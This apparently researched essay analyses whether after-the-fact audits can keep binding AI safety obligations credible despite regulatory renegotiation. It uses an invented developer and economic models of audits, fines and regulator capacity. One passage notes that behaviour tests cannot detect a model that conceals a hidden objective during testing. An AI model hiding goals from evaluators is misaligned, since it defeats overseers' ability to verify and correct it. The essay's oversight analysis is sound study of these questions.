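# After-the-fact audits as a way to keep binding AI safety obligations credible

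## Binding obligations, renegotiation and audits: the terms of the problem

A law or contract can require an AI developer to do a certain amount of safety work on its systems. Whether the developer does the work depends partly on what it expects to happen later. If it expects the government to grant a waiver, extend a deadline or settle for a small fine once the system is finished, the obligation loses much of its force even before anyone formally changes it. One possible remedy is an after-the-fact audit of what the developer did. Such audits cost money, require access to confidential records, and can go wrong.

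### An invented case

Calder is an invented company that trains large AI models. For each new model, the law requires it to run forty tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping with a cyberattack or with making a biological weapon, fix any problems the tests reveal, and rerun the failed tests. Calder faces a heavy fine if it does not comply. It does not need permission to release a model, but the regulator may inspect its records afterwards.

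Calder's staff run twenty-five of the forty tests, and several give bad results. The engineers fix some of the problems, but nobody reruns any tests, so the work takes six weeks instead of four months. By then the model is ready for release, customers are waiting and a rival is about to launch. Calder asks the regulator to accept a shorter list of tests for this model and to put off the full list until next year.

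The duty to test and repair is a *binding obligation*, a safety duty that carries a legal or contractual penalty if the developer breaks it. A voluntary pledge carries no such penalty. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) similarly defines a commitment as binding oneself to a course of action so that going back on it is impossible or costly, and counts a commitment as credible when other actors believe that whoever made it will follow through. In Calder's case, the government's commitment is the one in doubt, and Calder has to believe that the fine will still apply after the model is released.

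*Safety effort* is the work and money a developer puts into making a system safe. Calder's *shortfall* is the effort the law required and Calder did not make: fifteen tests, some of the repairs and all of the reruns. This effort is expensive. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a developer following a safety case, which is a structured argument that an AI system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, may need many experiments to build the argument and costly monitoring after release. It also has to forgo any use of the system that the argument does not cover, however lucrative. The harm from skimping may fall on others. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), a formal model of AI supply chains, assumes that the company providing the underlying model is not liable for accidents and suffers no direct loss of reputation from them,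 because it does not fully control what its customers do with the model.

*Renegotiation* means any change to an obligation or its penalty after the developer has acted on it. Waivers, delays, softer wording and cheap settlements all count. If the regulator had cut the list to twenty-five tests before Calder began, Calder would simply have had a lighter duty, but cutting it afterwards rewards Calder for guessing that the regulator would give way.

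Suppose inspectors arrive three months after the release, pull the logs of every test run and interview the engineers. This is *ex-post verification*, a check on whether the developer did what the obligation required, made after it has either done the work or skipped it. An "audit" is the act of checking. A developer must pass an *ex-ante check* before it may go ahead with training or release. Under such a rule, Calder would have to show its forty results and obtain a signature before launch.

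A regime can use both ex-ante checks and ex-post audits. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a scheme in which an international body first approves or rejects the developer's safety case. Verifying that the developer follows it is a separate task. An ex-ante check can stop a dangerous release, but it also delays harmless ones. An ex-post audit comes too late to stop a release by itself, so it works through the developer's expectations. Calder runs the last fifteen tests because it expects an audit, and a penalty if they are missing.

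*Audit quality* is how well an honest audit tells a shortfall from compliance. A poor audit may overlook Calder's missing tests, or it may wrongly find a shortfall at a company that ran all forty but kept untidy records. *Audit capture* occurs when an auditor suppresses or softens adverse findings because of its ties to the company it audits. This might happen if Calder chose and paid its own auditor and the auditor wanted the job again next year. Accounting research often combines the two concepts. *Measuring Audit Quality*, by Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, lists DeAngelo's (1981) definition of audit quality, the joint probability that an auditor discovers a breach and reports it, as one of the two most cited. But discovery and reporting fail for different reasons and call for different remedies. Better tools and deeper access help an auditor who cannot find the missing tests, but not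 one who has found them and doesn't want to report them.

*Regulator capacity* is the staff, money, expertise and legal access that limit the number and quality of audits. A regulator with six inspectors and twenty developers to watch has to leave some developers unaudited, and the developers know it. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose outside audits of the companies that build the most capable AI systems. They observe that most governments struggle to build and keep the necessary expertise. They estimate, "with very high uncertainty", that a light audit lasting from several weeks to a few months would cost $300,000 to $600,000, and the deepest kind several million dollars a year.

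### Why safety effort is hard to see

Nobody outside Calder can count its test runs, because the records sit on Calder's own computers and Calder decides who reads them. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, note that even under a law with extensive documentation duties, the developer still controls much of the relevant material, including training data, test protocols and the logs of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave). Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, point out that a company may satisfy a statute by attesting to its own conduct, even though the underlying claim remains very difficult for an outsider to verify.

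Two episodes at OpenAI illustrate how information about safety effort gets out. OpenAI had publicly committed 20% of its computing resources to research on controlling the most dangerous form of AI. According to *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), the team responsible never received those resources. Fortune (2024) also reported that OpenAI's staff had nine days to test the safety of its GPT-4o model before launch, a situation similar to Calder's. Both accounts rest on unnamed sources, and the 20% was a public promise rather than a legal duty, so neither shows a breach of a binding obligation. But without insiders, the public would have had little information about either episode.

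Quartz, relaying the story about computing power, cited a source who said OpenAI had never settled whether the 20% meant 20% in each of four years or 5% a year for four years. The two readings differ by a factor of four in any one year. Even an auditor with complete access to the logs would have needed someone to say what the company owed before working out how far it fell short. Calder's law avoids this problem by listing forty tests, but real obligations are often vaguer.

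When serious accidents are rare, waiting to see whether one happens is a poor way to judge whether a company has met its safety obligations. Suppose, using invented figures, that Calder's model has a 1% chance of causing a serious accident in a given year if Calder does all the required work, and a 4% chance if it does not. A year without a serious accident is then 99% likely with full effort and 96% likely without it, so such a year is almost no evidence of whether Calder did the work. An accident is weak evidence as well, since a careful company can be unlucky.

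Research on self-driving cars has quantified a similar difficulty. In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock (2016) estimated that such cars would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability in terms of deaths and injuries. They calculated that this would take existing fleets tens and sometimes hundreds of years, even under aggressive assumptions about testing. Cars at least accumulate miles that resemble one another, whereas a developer that replaces its model every few months starts a new record each time.

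### Auditing the effort and testing the product

An auditor could examine Calder's model instead of Calder's conduct by asking the model questions, trying to make it misbehave, and reporting the results. Most outside assessors of AI have done this kind of product testing. Brundage and colleagues surveyed practice up to December 2025 and found that assessments concentrated on technical systems, often on models alone, and paid comparatively little attention to how companies manage risk. They also found that most assessors had only an ordinary user's access.

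The two activities establish different things, as two sample conclusions in *Frontier AI Auditing* show. In the sample for the lightest type of audit, the auditors found no evidence in three weeks of testing that the system could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. In the sample for the next level up, the auditors reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that the company had followed its release procedure. Only the second conclusion would be relevant to Calder's forty tests. To let auditors reach it, Brundage and colleagues would give them samples of training and testing logs, records of decisions and of how the company allocated its computing power, and interviews with staff in several departments. They say the lightest audit cannot detect a gap between a company's documents and its actual practice.

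Tests of a model's behaviour also cannot show that it has no hidden objective, because a model that conceals one during testing leaves the same record as a model that never had one. Seth and Sankarapu accept that such tests can establish that a model has some ability, or measure its biases.

An audit of effort does not remove that limit. It can establish that Calder ran all forty tests, but if those were the wrong tests, the model may still be dangerous even though Calder has complied. The audit does offer a fair way to hold the developer to account for what was in its power. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the American body that inspects the work of auditing firms, takes a similar approach in financial regulation. Its inspectors check whether the audit team did its job on a given engagement. Aobdia, who has studied the inspections, argues that this makes their findings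 a cleaner measure, because the quality of the client's own accounts does not affect them.

### Breaking a rule and changing it

If Calder skips fifteen tests, it breaks a rule, whereas if the regulator agrees to a shorter list, the government changes the rule. The two can look the same from the outside, because either way a model goes on sale after twenty-five tests. An audit can reveal Calder's shortfall, but if a waiver has already made that shortfall lawful, the auditor can report only that Calder ran twenty-five tests, not that it committed a breach.

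A government can change a rule without giving in to the company it regulates, and one that could never correct its rules would enforce some foolish ones. The fifteen tests may have turned out to be useless, or a better method may have replaced them. But Calder will offer such reasons whether or not they are true, and it knows more about the tests than the regulator does.

Developers also rewrite their own promises, which neither breaks nor changes the law. *Silent Revision* (2026), which traces the wording of developers' safety frameworks over time, records that the AI company Anthropic committed to pause in certain circumstances and later changed this to a commitment to "act promptly to reduce interim risk". Anthropic didn't need any government's agreement because the original commitment was voluntary.

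### Finding a shortfall and acting on it

An audit produces a finding, but someone else has to impose the fine, and they may lack the legal authority, the budget for a court case or the political backing. Brundage and colleagues say that auditing complements regulation but does not replace it, because there have to be meaningful standards to audit against and strong incentives to meet them.

Burnat and Davidson's formal model suggests that weak powers also discourage people from looking for problems in the first place. In the model, a vendor sells an AI system to a business customer, who may then monitor it. Monitoring is worthwhile only if the customer can act on the evidence, such as by claiming compensation or leaving. Once the system is embedded in the customer's work, leaving is expensive, so the customer monitors less. The vendor then faces less risk of exposure and does less to reduce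 harm, while still meeting the visible requirements. In their worked example, with customers heavily locked in and no independent audit, the vendor makes less than 40% of the effort that would be best for society. Making it easier to switch suppliers raises the figure to 55%, and adding independent audits as well raises it to 100%. These percentages are not estimates, because the inputs are illustrative, but the same mechanism applies to a regulator that sees no point in inspecting Calder because it expects to grant the waiver anyway.

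### The question, and the evidence that bears on it

Can a costly audit after the fact keep a binding safety obligation credible when everybody knows the government may soften the obligation later? And how far does the answer depend on the audit's quality, the regulator's capacity and the auditor's independence? Calder's decision depends on whether skipping the work saves it more than the penalty it expects, given the chances that no audit takes place, the audit misses the shortfall, the auditor doesn't report it, or the government lets Calder off.

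Formal models can show when that comparison favours compliance and which assumptions the result depends on. No published model of AI development seems to combine audits with renegotiation. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models agreements to restrain AI development, assumes that verification findings are truthful and public, and it does not solve for renegotiation. Burnat and Davidson treat the scale of the penalty as fixed. The theory therefore has to combine parts that economists developed for other purposes. Field studies of auditing in other industries show how auditors and firms behaved when the rules or the auditors' pay changed, though those industries had more firms and more settled standards than AI has. The record of AI rules shows whether governments soften obligations and at what stage, but it cannot easily show what developers would have done had they expected no softening.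 Audits of AI developers show what auditors have managed to see and report, but because most have been voluntary, they are weaker evidence of whether the prospect of an audit changes what a reluctant developer does.

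## Why renegotiation weakens a binding rule, and how an audit can repair it

A government sets a safety rule, and the developer then does its safety work unseen. The two sides may then renegotiate the rule, and an audit and a penalty may follow. Under the law that applies to Calder, the model goes on sale before any audit, but a law could also ban the sale until Calder has finished its forty tests and repairs.

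### Why a regulator gives way

A regulator may find a release ban harder to uphold, even though it looks like the tougher law. Suppose Calder's new model is worth 100 to the public if it goes on sale on time. It also brings an expected harm of 10 if Calder does all the safety work during development, and 40 if Calder skimps. These figures are invented and share a common unit. The work costs Calder 10 and prevents 30 of expected harm, so it is well worth doing.

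Calder skimps, finishes the model and asks for a waiver. Assume the regulator knows exactly what happened. If it upholds the ban permanently, the public gets nothing. If it makes Calder do the work now, the delay cuts the model's value to 60, which leaves 50 after the remaining harm of 10. A waiver leaves 60. The regulator therefore grants the waiver, although the public would have had 90 if Calder had done the work on time. Calder can predict this, so it skips the work and keeps the 10.

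Economists call a policy time-inconsistent when the government has good reason to announce it and good reason to abandon it later. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, gave the example of a flood plain. A government that wants nobody to build there announces that it will not pay for dams. But once houses are built, protecting them is worth the money, so people who foresee this build anyway. Dewatripont and Maskin (1995), in *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies*, applied similar reasoning to lending. A bank that has already put money into a poor project may lose less by lending again than by closing the project down, so borrowers who expect a second loan bring the bank poor projects.

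In each of these cases, carrying out the threat would destroy something valuable. A fine instead moves money from Calder to the treasury and leaves the model on the market, so a regulator should have less reason to waive a fine than a ban. It still has some reason to do so, because collecting the fine may take years of litigation, Calder may threaten to dismiss staff, and ministers may worry about helping a foreign rival.

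The obvious remedy, a government promise never to renegotiate, is hard to make binding. *Self-Revealing Renegotiation* (Attar, Bozzoli and Strausz, 2026) points out that courts generally refuse to enforce contract clauses that forbid later changes. It cites a 1919 New York judgment in which Justice Cardozo voided such a clause, writing that "Those who make a contract, may unmake it." Legislatures can usually amend their own statutes as well. The official who decides on a waiver may also serve a different government from the one that made the rule. In an American example from *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a 2023 executive order required companies building powerful AI models to share safety details with the government, and the duty ended when President Trump rescinded the order.

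### Renegotiation when the effort is hidden

The regulator in the release-ban example knew that Calder had skimped. Hidden effort can create a further difficulty even when the regulator believes that the developer did everything right. In *Moral Hazard and Renegotiation in Agency Contracts*, Fudenberg and Tirole (1990) studied a contract between a principal, who pays for work, and an agent, who does it, such as a buyer and a contractor. The two sides may rewrite the contract after the agent's effort but before its consequences appear.

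The buyer does not mind risk, but the contractor does. The buyer can see whether the result is good or bad, but not how carefully the contractor works. Careful work makes a good result more likely. To get careful work, the buyer must pay more for a good result than for a bad one.

In an invented example, careful work has an 80% chance of a good result and careless work has a 40% chance. The contractor would do careless work for a guaranteed payment of 100, but would want a guaranteed 122 for careful work. If the contractor's satisfaction rises with the logarithm of its pay, a standard way to represent dislike of risk, the cheapest contract that makes careful work worthwhile pays about 135 for a good result and 82 for a bad one. The buyer then pays a careful contractor about 124 on average. That is 2 more than the guaranteed payment of 122, because the contractor wants compensation for the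 risk.

Once the work is over, the risk no longer serves any purpose. A buyer who is sure that the contractor took care will offer to replace the risky payment with a guaranteed 122. The contractor will accept, and the buyer will save 2. But a contractor who foresees the offer will work carelessly and collect 122 for work it would have done for 100. In the working-paper version of the article, Fudenberg and Tirole (1988) prove more generally that when the parties can renegotiate, the probability of high effort must be strictly less than one.

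Some careful work survives if the buyer is unsure enough. When a fair number of contractors have been careless, the buyer cannot offer safer pay to the careful ones without also paying the careless ones more, since they would claim to have been careful too. The buyer then leaves the risky payment in place, and the contractor keeps its reason to take care. Let x be the probability of careful work, and let p and p′ be the chances of a good result with and without care. With logarithmic utility and the payments above, Fudenberg and Tirole's formula for the highest sustainable x becomes

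x / (1 − x) = 100(p − p′) / [p(1 − p)(135 − 82)]

With p = 0.8 and p′ = 0.4, x is about 0.82. If careful work were so demanding that the contractor wanted a guaranteed 182 for it, the contract would need a much wider gap between good and bad pay, and the ceiling would fall to about 0.57.

A probability of 0.82 can arise without each contractor deciding at random. Fudenberg and Tirole show that nearly the same outcome appears when contractors differ slightly, and privately, in how much they dislike careful work. Those who mind it least take care, and the others do not. In a regulated industry, the ceiling would apply to the share of companies that comply. Fudenberg and Tirole's applications include warranties on defence equipment. A contractor may dislike risk because the project is large relative to the company, and the two sides have plenty of time to rewrite the warranty because nobody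 knows for years how durable the equipment is.

The theorem applies only partly to Calder. It depends on the contractor's dislike of risk, and Fudenberg and Tirole remark that the ceiling disappears if the agent is risk-neutral. A large company facing a fine that is small relative to its assets may be close to risk-neutral. Calder's regulator is also more likely to give way because of delay, litigation or politics than because it wants to spare Calder risk. The timing of renegotiation is still a danger, because the parties rewrite the terms when the effort can no longer change and only the developer knows what it was.

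It also matters who may propose new terms. Wickelgren (2003), in *Moral Hazard and Renegotiation*, contrasts Fudenberg and Tirole's result with work by Ma (1994) and Matthews (1995), who let the contractor make the offer. The buyer can then infer that a contractor who asks for safer pay was careless. A careful contractor doesn't ask, and careful work remains possible with certainty. This suggests letting only the developer ask for relief, and treating the request as a reason to look more closely.

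Wickelgren finds that this protection is fragile. If the principal can make even one offer in any round of talks, the outcome is the one Fudenberg and Tirole describe, regardless of who goes first or last. If nobody knows how many rounds there will be, the ceiling on effort is even lower. Governments often postpone a deadline for a whole industry without waiting for any company to ask, so they are closer to a principal who can make offers.

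Attar and colleagues claim that a better-designed contract can remove the limit entirely. In their scheme, the agent responds to any offer of new terms by privately reporting it under the original contract. The original terms then become either better or worse for the agent at random, and only the agent learns which. The agent accepts the principal's new offer only if the original terms became worse. Any attempt to renegotiate therefore leaves the principal worse off, so the principal does not try, and the agent makes the high effort with certainty. Attar and colleagues say existing blockchain software can keep the reports secret during the talks and make them verifiable when the contract takes effect. The scheme may suit a contract between a developer and a customer, but it gives less protection against a legislature, which can pass a new law without making the developer an offer.

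### An audit before the waiver, or after it

The buyer's difficulty shrinks if it learns how careful the contractor was before it makes a new offer. Hermalin and Katz (1991), in *Moral Hazard and Verifiability*, found that renegotiation can leave a principal better off when the principal has seen evidence that a court could not use. In the example above, the buyer would offer a guaranteed 122 to a careful contractor but only 100 to a careless one, because the risky contract is worth only 100 to a contractor with a 40% chance of a good result. Both would accept, and the buyer would save money either way. Each contractor would end up with what the original contract was worth to it, so renegotiation would not weaken the incentive to take care.

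In Calder's case, this is a reason to finish the audit before anyone decides on a waiver. A regulator that has the report can excuse a developer that ran all forty tests from some pointless paperwork, and refuse a waiver to one that ran twenty-five. If the waiver comes first, both developers get the same relief. A later audit is still useful when the renegotiation has only moved a deadline or reduced a fine, because some duty and some penalty remain.

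However, an early audit does not make the regulator more willing to enforce the rule. In the release-ban example, the regulator knew everything and still gave way. The buyer in Hermalin and Katz's setting holds firm because the original contract applies if the talks fail, and the buyer has no reason to offer a careless contractor better terms. A regulator deciding whether to approve a finished product does have a reason to make concessions. Its position would be closer to the buyer's if an adverse audit triggered the fine automatically, so that someone would have to cancel it openly, with the findings already on record.

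### The audit condition

How much renegotiation an obligation can withstand depends on Calder's costs and on every step between a shortfall and a paid penalty. The calculation is simple arithmetic rather than a published theorem about AI, and it assumes that Calder weighs penalties by their average size.

Let c be the cost of the safety work that Calder can skip, and F the penalty. With probability a, an auditor examines Calder in the relevant period. An honest audit reports a real shortfall with probability q, and wrongly reports one at a compliant company with probability f. The auditor suppresses an adverse finding with probability κ, and renegotiation removes a penalty that is due with probability ρ. If Calder falls short, its expected penalty is

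a × q × (1 − κ) × (1 − ρ) × F

If Calder complies, it pays c for the work and still runs some risk of a wrongful penalty. Its total expected cost is

c + a × f × (1 − κ) × (1 − ρ) × F

Complying costs no more than falling short when the second amount is no larger than the first. Rearranged, this gives the audit condition:

a(1 − κ)(1 − ρ)(q − f)F ≥ c

The left side is the extra penalty that Calder expects from a shortfall. It is a product, so it is zero if any factor is zero. For example, even a perfect audit achieves nothing if Calder is certain of a waiver. The error rate f enters with a minus sign because a company has less reason to do the work if it expects punishment either way.

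Let c = 10, F = 100, a = 0.5, q = 0.6 and f = 0.1, and suppose for now that the auditor reports whatever it finds, so κ = 0. With no renegotiation, the expected extra penalty is 0.5 × 0.5 × 100 = 25, well above the 10 Calder would save. The table shows what happens as waivers become more likely.

| Chance that renegotiation removes the penalty (ρ) | Expected cost if Calder complies | Expected cost if Calder falls short |
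|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 30 |
| 0.6 | 12 | 12 |
| 0.8 | 11 | 6 |

Compliance fails once ρ exceeds 0.6. The inputs are invented and don't estimate the real chance of a waiver, but they show that an obligation can work even when enforcement is uncertain. Calder complies here even if it expects the government to cancel half of all penalties, because the audit makes the remaining penalties a sufficient deterrent. Without an audit, the left side of the condition is zero, and a firmer government makes no difference unless the shortfall is discovered some other way. Similarly, a regulator that always settles for half the fine has the same average effect as one that waives half of all fines.

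A serious accident can reveal a shortfall. In the earlier figures, the yearly chance of an accident is 4% with skimped work and 1% with full work. Because the difference is only three percentage points, a fine that applied only after an accident would have to be more than 333 to outweigh a saving of 10. With the audit in the example, and no renegotiation, a fine of 40 is enough. The audit's advantage shrinks if audits are poor. Burnat and Davidson conclude from their own model that penalties tied to outcomes still have some deterrent effect when ordinary detection is weak.

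Raising F helps satisfy the condition only if ρ doesn't rise too much in response. In the example, doubling the fine to 200 would keep Calder compliant at any ρ up to 0.8. But a larger fine also gives the developer more reason to lobby and the government more reason to worry about the consequences, so ρ may rise. If a fine of 100 has a 50% chance of surviving, the expected extra penalty is 12.5. If doubling it cuts that chance to 15%, the expected extra penalty falls to 7.5, and Calder skips the work. The same caution applies to a and κ, because they depend on the regulator's incentive to pay for audits and the auditor's incentive to report what it finds.

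Calder also has to guess ρ. A firm regulator would like Calder to believe it is firm, but a lenient one has every reason to make the same announcements. In *Hidden Commitment Power is Powerless*, Li (2026) analyses a related problem, in which a principal offers a contract that it may later break, and only the principal knows how tempting that will be. Under a standard restriction on what the other side may infer from an unexpected offer, every principal does only as well as if it were known to be the least reliable kind. In Li's debt example, a borrower whose seizable assets are worth 0.75 could credibly promise an interest rate of 50%, and one with 0.24 could promise only 20%. If lenders cannot tell them apart, both have to borrow on the weaker borrower's terms.

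The result applies to regulators only by analogy. Li's applications are debt and public procurement, where breaking the promise hurts the party that relied on it, whereas a waiver pleases the developer. Li also notes that earlier studies found that private information about commitment matters in repeated relationships, and a regulator deals with the same few developers year after year. Still, it seems reasonable to conclude that a regulator's private resolve probably does little for ρ, and that a visible limit on how lenient any official in the post can be, such as a statutory minimum fine, should do more.

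### Two models of AI rules

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models AI safety rules directly. One company, the generalist, builds a general-purpose model, and another, the specialist, adapts it for a particular use. The regulator first announces a minimum safety level, or floor, for one or both companies. The companies then agree on how to share the revenue. Next, the generalist decides how safe to make the model, and the specialist decides how much safety to add. In the simplest version, revenue rises in proportion to the final level of safety, and each company's cost is proportional to the square of the safety it adds.

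Suppose that each unit of safety brings in revenue of 4, the companies split it equally, and adding s units of safety costs s². With no regulation, each company adds 1 unit, so the product's safety is 2 and each company earns 3. If a regulator sets a floor of 1.8 for the specialist alone, the generalist adds nothing, because the specialist has to reach 1.8 in any case. The product's safety falls to 1.8, which is the backfiring effect, and the generalist earns 3.6 while the specialist earns only 0.36.

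Well-chosen minimum safety levels for both companies reverse this effect. If the generalist must reach at least 1.2 and the final product at least 2.3, safety rises to 2.3 and the companies earn about 3.2 and 3.4, each more than it earned without regulation. Each company gains because the other cannot hold back on safety, which is why Laufer and colleagues call regulating both a commitment mechanism.

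The mechanism works only if both floors hold. In the model, a company must either meet its floor or leave the market, and it cannot fall short quietly or obtain a waiver. With the same numbers, if the generalist expected the government to drop the generalist's floor but keep the specialist's, it would add only about 0.16 units. The specialist would do nearly all the work and make no profit. Laufer and colleagues therefore show what a credible rule could achieve but leave open how to make it credible.

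The backfiring effect may also depend on their assumptions. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* models several competing specialists and a more detailed bargain over fees, and does not find the effect. In that model, minimum safety levels raise investment whether they apply upstream or downstream. Strict minimums also cut profits and might drive the model's provider out of the market, and a developer could threaten to leave when it asks for a waiver.

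In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) look for a rule that the regulator would not want to change later. In their model, a company decides in each period how far to scale up a technology that may prove beneficial or harmful, and it can never scale back down. Both sides learn about the dangers from wider use and from waiting. But the company may know more than the regulator, and it may bear less of the harm or capture more of the gain than society does.

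Their solution is a cap on the scale of the technology in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives. A company below the cap pays nothing, and no company may exceed it. The cap follows the path the regulator would choose if it controlled the technology itself. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this rule gives the best guaranteed result, however the company learns and whatever its preferences. When the technology has a finite number of possible levels, it is also the only such rule that is time-consistent, meaning that the regulator could not switch at any later point to a rule that was never worse and sometimes better.

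They describe three ways other rules fail this test. The company may stop or carry on to influence the next version of the rule. The regulator may learn enough to discard the possibilities that once justified the rule. Or the technology may already have grown to a scale where the regulator no longer wants to follow through, which is close to what happened with Calder's waiver.

A rule that adjusts to the evidence removes one good excuse for renegotiation, because the regulator has already built the reasonable corrections into it. The rule relies on the regulator observing how far the company has scaled up. A regulator may be able to observe computing power or the number of users, but it cannot observe in the same way whether Calder reran a failed test. In the model, the regulator also has the same aims in every period, so the model offers no protection against a new government with different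 aims.

### What a company can pay, and what a fine cannot undo

The audit condition allows any value of F, but a company can lose no more than it owns. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, gave this as one reason to prefer safety rules that apply in advance over lawsuits after the harm. In the running example, if everything Calder owns is worth 80, the largest expected extra penalty is 20, and Calder stops complying once ρ exceeds 0.5 instead of 0.6. If Calder owns only 30, the largest expected extra penalty is 7.5, and Calder skips the work even if the government never waives a fine.

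This objection is stronger against penalties for accidents than against penalties for skipped work. A catastrophe could cost far more than any company owns, so no penalty a company could pay would match the harm. A fine for skipping tests only has to outweigh what Calder saved by skipping them, after allowing for the chance that it escapes the fine. A rich developer can probably pay that. A new company with little money may not be able to, and the government would probably waive a fine that threatened to bankrupt a company it would not allow to collapse. Depositing the money before training begins would ensure that Calder can pay, but the government might still return the deposit.

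A fine cannot undo the damage from a serious accident. Some developers will misjudge the odds of a penalty, or care more about beating a rival than about a possible fine next year. Even if nineteen out of twenty developers comply, the last one may release a dangerous model, and the damage may be permanent by the time the auditors arrive. An ex-ante check has a clear advantage in such cases because it can stop a developer that no penalty would deter, and it does not depend on the developer's ability to pay. The irreversibility in Koh and Sanguanmoo's model also favors ex-ante checks, because holding back today keeps open the option of stopping tomorrow.

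But a government can renegotiate an ex-ante check too. A release ban is one, and Calder's regulator waived it because the finished model was worth more released than withheld. A check before training would have left the regulator in a better position. At that stage, insisting on the safety work yields 90 and not insisting yields 60, so the regulator prefers to insist. After training, insisting yields 50 and a waiver yields 60. However, a check before training can only examine a plan. Calder can promise forty tests, receive its permit and run twenty-five, so someone still has to find out afterwards how many it ran.

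*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes devices that would let the user of AI chips commit them to a set of rules for a fixed period. The user could not revoke the rules during that period, and other parties could verify the commitment. Companies or governments could make their commitments conditional on one another's, and renew them well before they expire, so that a refusal to renew would give the others some warning. For rules that a chip can enforce, this would bring ρ close to zero until the period ends. It would help less with the work that Calder skipped, because engineers have to repair a model and judge whether the repair succeeded, and checking that work still takes an audit.

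## How audit quality and regulator capacity change the result

An audit can keep an obligation credible only if developers believe it will happen. Suppose Calder has released its model and the regulator is deciding whether to send in inspectors, at a cost of k. Calder has already run its forty tests or skipped some, and an inspection cannot change that. If Calder ran them all because it feared an audit, the inspectors will find nothing wrong, and the regulator would do better to save the money. Calder can foresee this, so the threat of an audit is open to the same doubt as the threat of a release ban.

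### The promise to audit

Early economic models of auditing assumed that this difficulty would not arise. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, studied people who trade claims on incomes that nobody else can see without paying for a check. The model helps explain ordinary debt, in which a borrower repays a fixed sum and the lender pays for a check only if the borrower claims to be unable to repay. Because the borrower expects the check, it has no reason to lie. But a lender who knows this will believe the claim and prefer to save the cost of the check. Townsend considers only contracts in which people submit to verification and honour claims as they agreed beforehand, so the model rules out the lender skipping the check.

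*Auditing Without Commitment* (Khalil, 1997) models a principal who cannot commit in advance to auditing. The principal buys output from an agent who knows its own production costs and may misreport them, and decides whether to audit only after production. An earlier version, in *Essays on Information Gathering in Principal-Agent Contracts* (Khalil, 1991), describes the audit probability as a best reply to the agent's probability of misreporting. If no agent ever lied, the best reply would be never to audit. Some lying therefore has to remain, and the principal can reduce it only by accepting less efficient production. Khalil also finds that audits are more frequent than they would be if the principal could commit to them, so a high audit rate can be a sign of weak commitment.

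Two related papers reach similar conclusions about misreporting. In *Contracting under Ex Post Moral Hazard and Non-Commitment*, insured people sometimes misstate their losses, and in *Project Financing when the Principal Cannot Commit*, entrepreneurs sometimes misstate their returns.

### How often developers fall short

A simple inspection game shows the size of the problem. Assume for now that auditors report whatever they find and that the government never waives a penalty, so κ = ρ = 0. Let V be what catching a shortfall is worth to the regulator. This might include the harm that late repairs can still prevent and the public credit for a successful case. If a share s of developers fall short, an audit brings the regulator sqV on average and costs k. The regulator is indifferent between auditing and staying away when

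s = k / (qV)

A developer is indifferent between complying and falling short when the two sides of the audit condition are equal, which gives

a = c / ((q − f)F)

Neither side can settle on a fixed choice, because if every developer complied, the regulator would stop auditing and developers would start to skimp. If they all skimped instead, the regulator would audit them all and they would stop. The game is in equilibrium only when both equations hold. With k = 5, V = 50 and the earlier values of c = 10, F = 100, q = 0.6 and f = 0.1, one developer in six falls short and the regulator audits one developer in five. The table varies one number at a time.

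| Change | Share of developers that fall short | Audit probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 0.20 |
| Fine F doubled to 200 | 17% | 0.10 |
| Detection rate q raised to 0.9 | 11% | 0.125 |
| False-finding rate f raised to 0.3 | 17% | 0.33 |
| Audit cost k halved to 2.5 | 8% | 0.20 |
| Developer's saving c halved to 5 | 17% | 0.10 |

Doubling the fine halves the number of audits but leaves shortfalls unchanged. A larger fine makes developers more careful at first, but the regulator then catches fewer of them and cuts back its audits until skimping is as tempting as before. Raising audit accuracy, q, does reduce shortfalls, because a more accurate audit is worth carrying out even when few developers are skimping.

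Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, derive the same pattern for a different setting, in which one AI model solves problems and another decides whether to check the answers. A heavier penalty for the solver lowers the rate of checking, while the rate of bad answers depends only on the checker's rewards and costs. They also find that the balance between solver and checker is generally unstable when both adjust gradually. A regulator and its developers might also swing between lax years and strict ones, and the figures in the table would then be rough averages.

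The result about fines depends on V staying the same when F rises. A regulator that values the fine itself, perhaps because the money goes into its own budget, will audit more when fines are larger, and shortfalls will then decrease.

A regulator that could bind itself to audit slightly more than one developer in five would have no shortfalls and would spend almost the same on audits. In the earlier example, the safety work prevented 30 of expected harm. When the regulator can't bind itself, one developer in six skips that work, so the public bears an extra 5 of expected harm per developer each year.

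If qV is less than k, which in this example means V is below about 8.3, the regulator never audits and every developer falls short, however large the fine. V could be that low if finding a breach would embarrass the agency because its own government had promoted the product, or if officials expect ministers to cancel the fine. A high ρ can therefore discourage audits as well as reduce the penalties that follow them.

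False findings do more damage than the table shows, because its figures leave out the harm to the regulator. Suppose the regulator loses 20 from each one, through lost appeals and public embarrassment. The share of developers that fall short then rises from 17% to about 22%, because the regulator needs a better chance of finding a real breach before it will risk an audit.

### Too few inspectors

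So far the regulator has been free to audit as often as it likes. Suppose instead that it can do only one audit a year and oversees ten developers. The audit probability is then 0.1, and the extra penalty a developer expects from a shortfall is 0.1 × 0.5 × 100 = 5. This is less than the 10 it saves, so all ten skip the work. The regulator would do more audits if it could, since each one now brings in 30 on average and costs 5, but it has no more inspectors.

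Doubling the fine to 200 makes an audit probability of 0.1 just sufficient, provided the government is no more likely to waive the larger fine. Fines and inspectors can therefore substitute for each other when a regulator is already auditing as much as it can. Better audits alone would not be enough, because even with q at 0.9 the regulator would need to audit one developer in eight.

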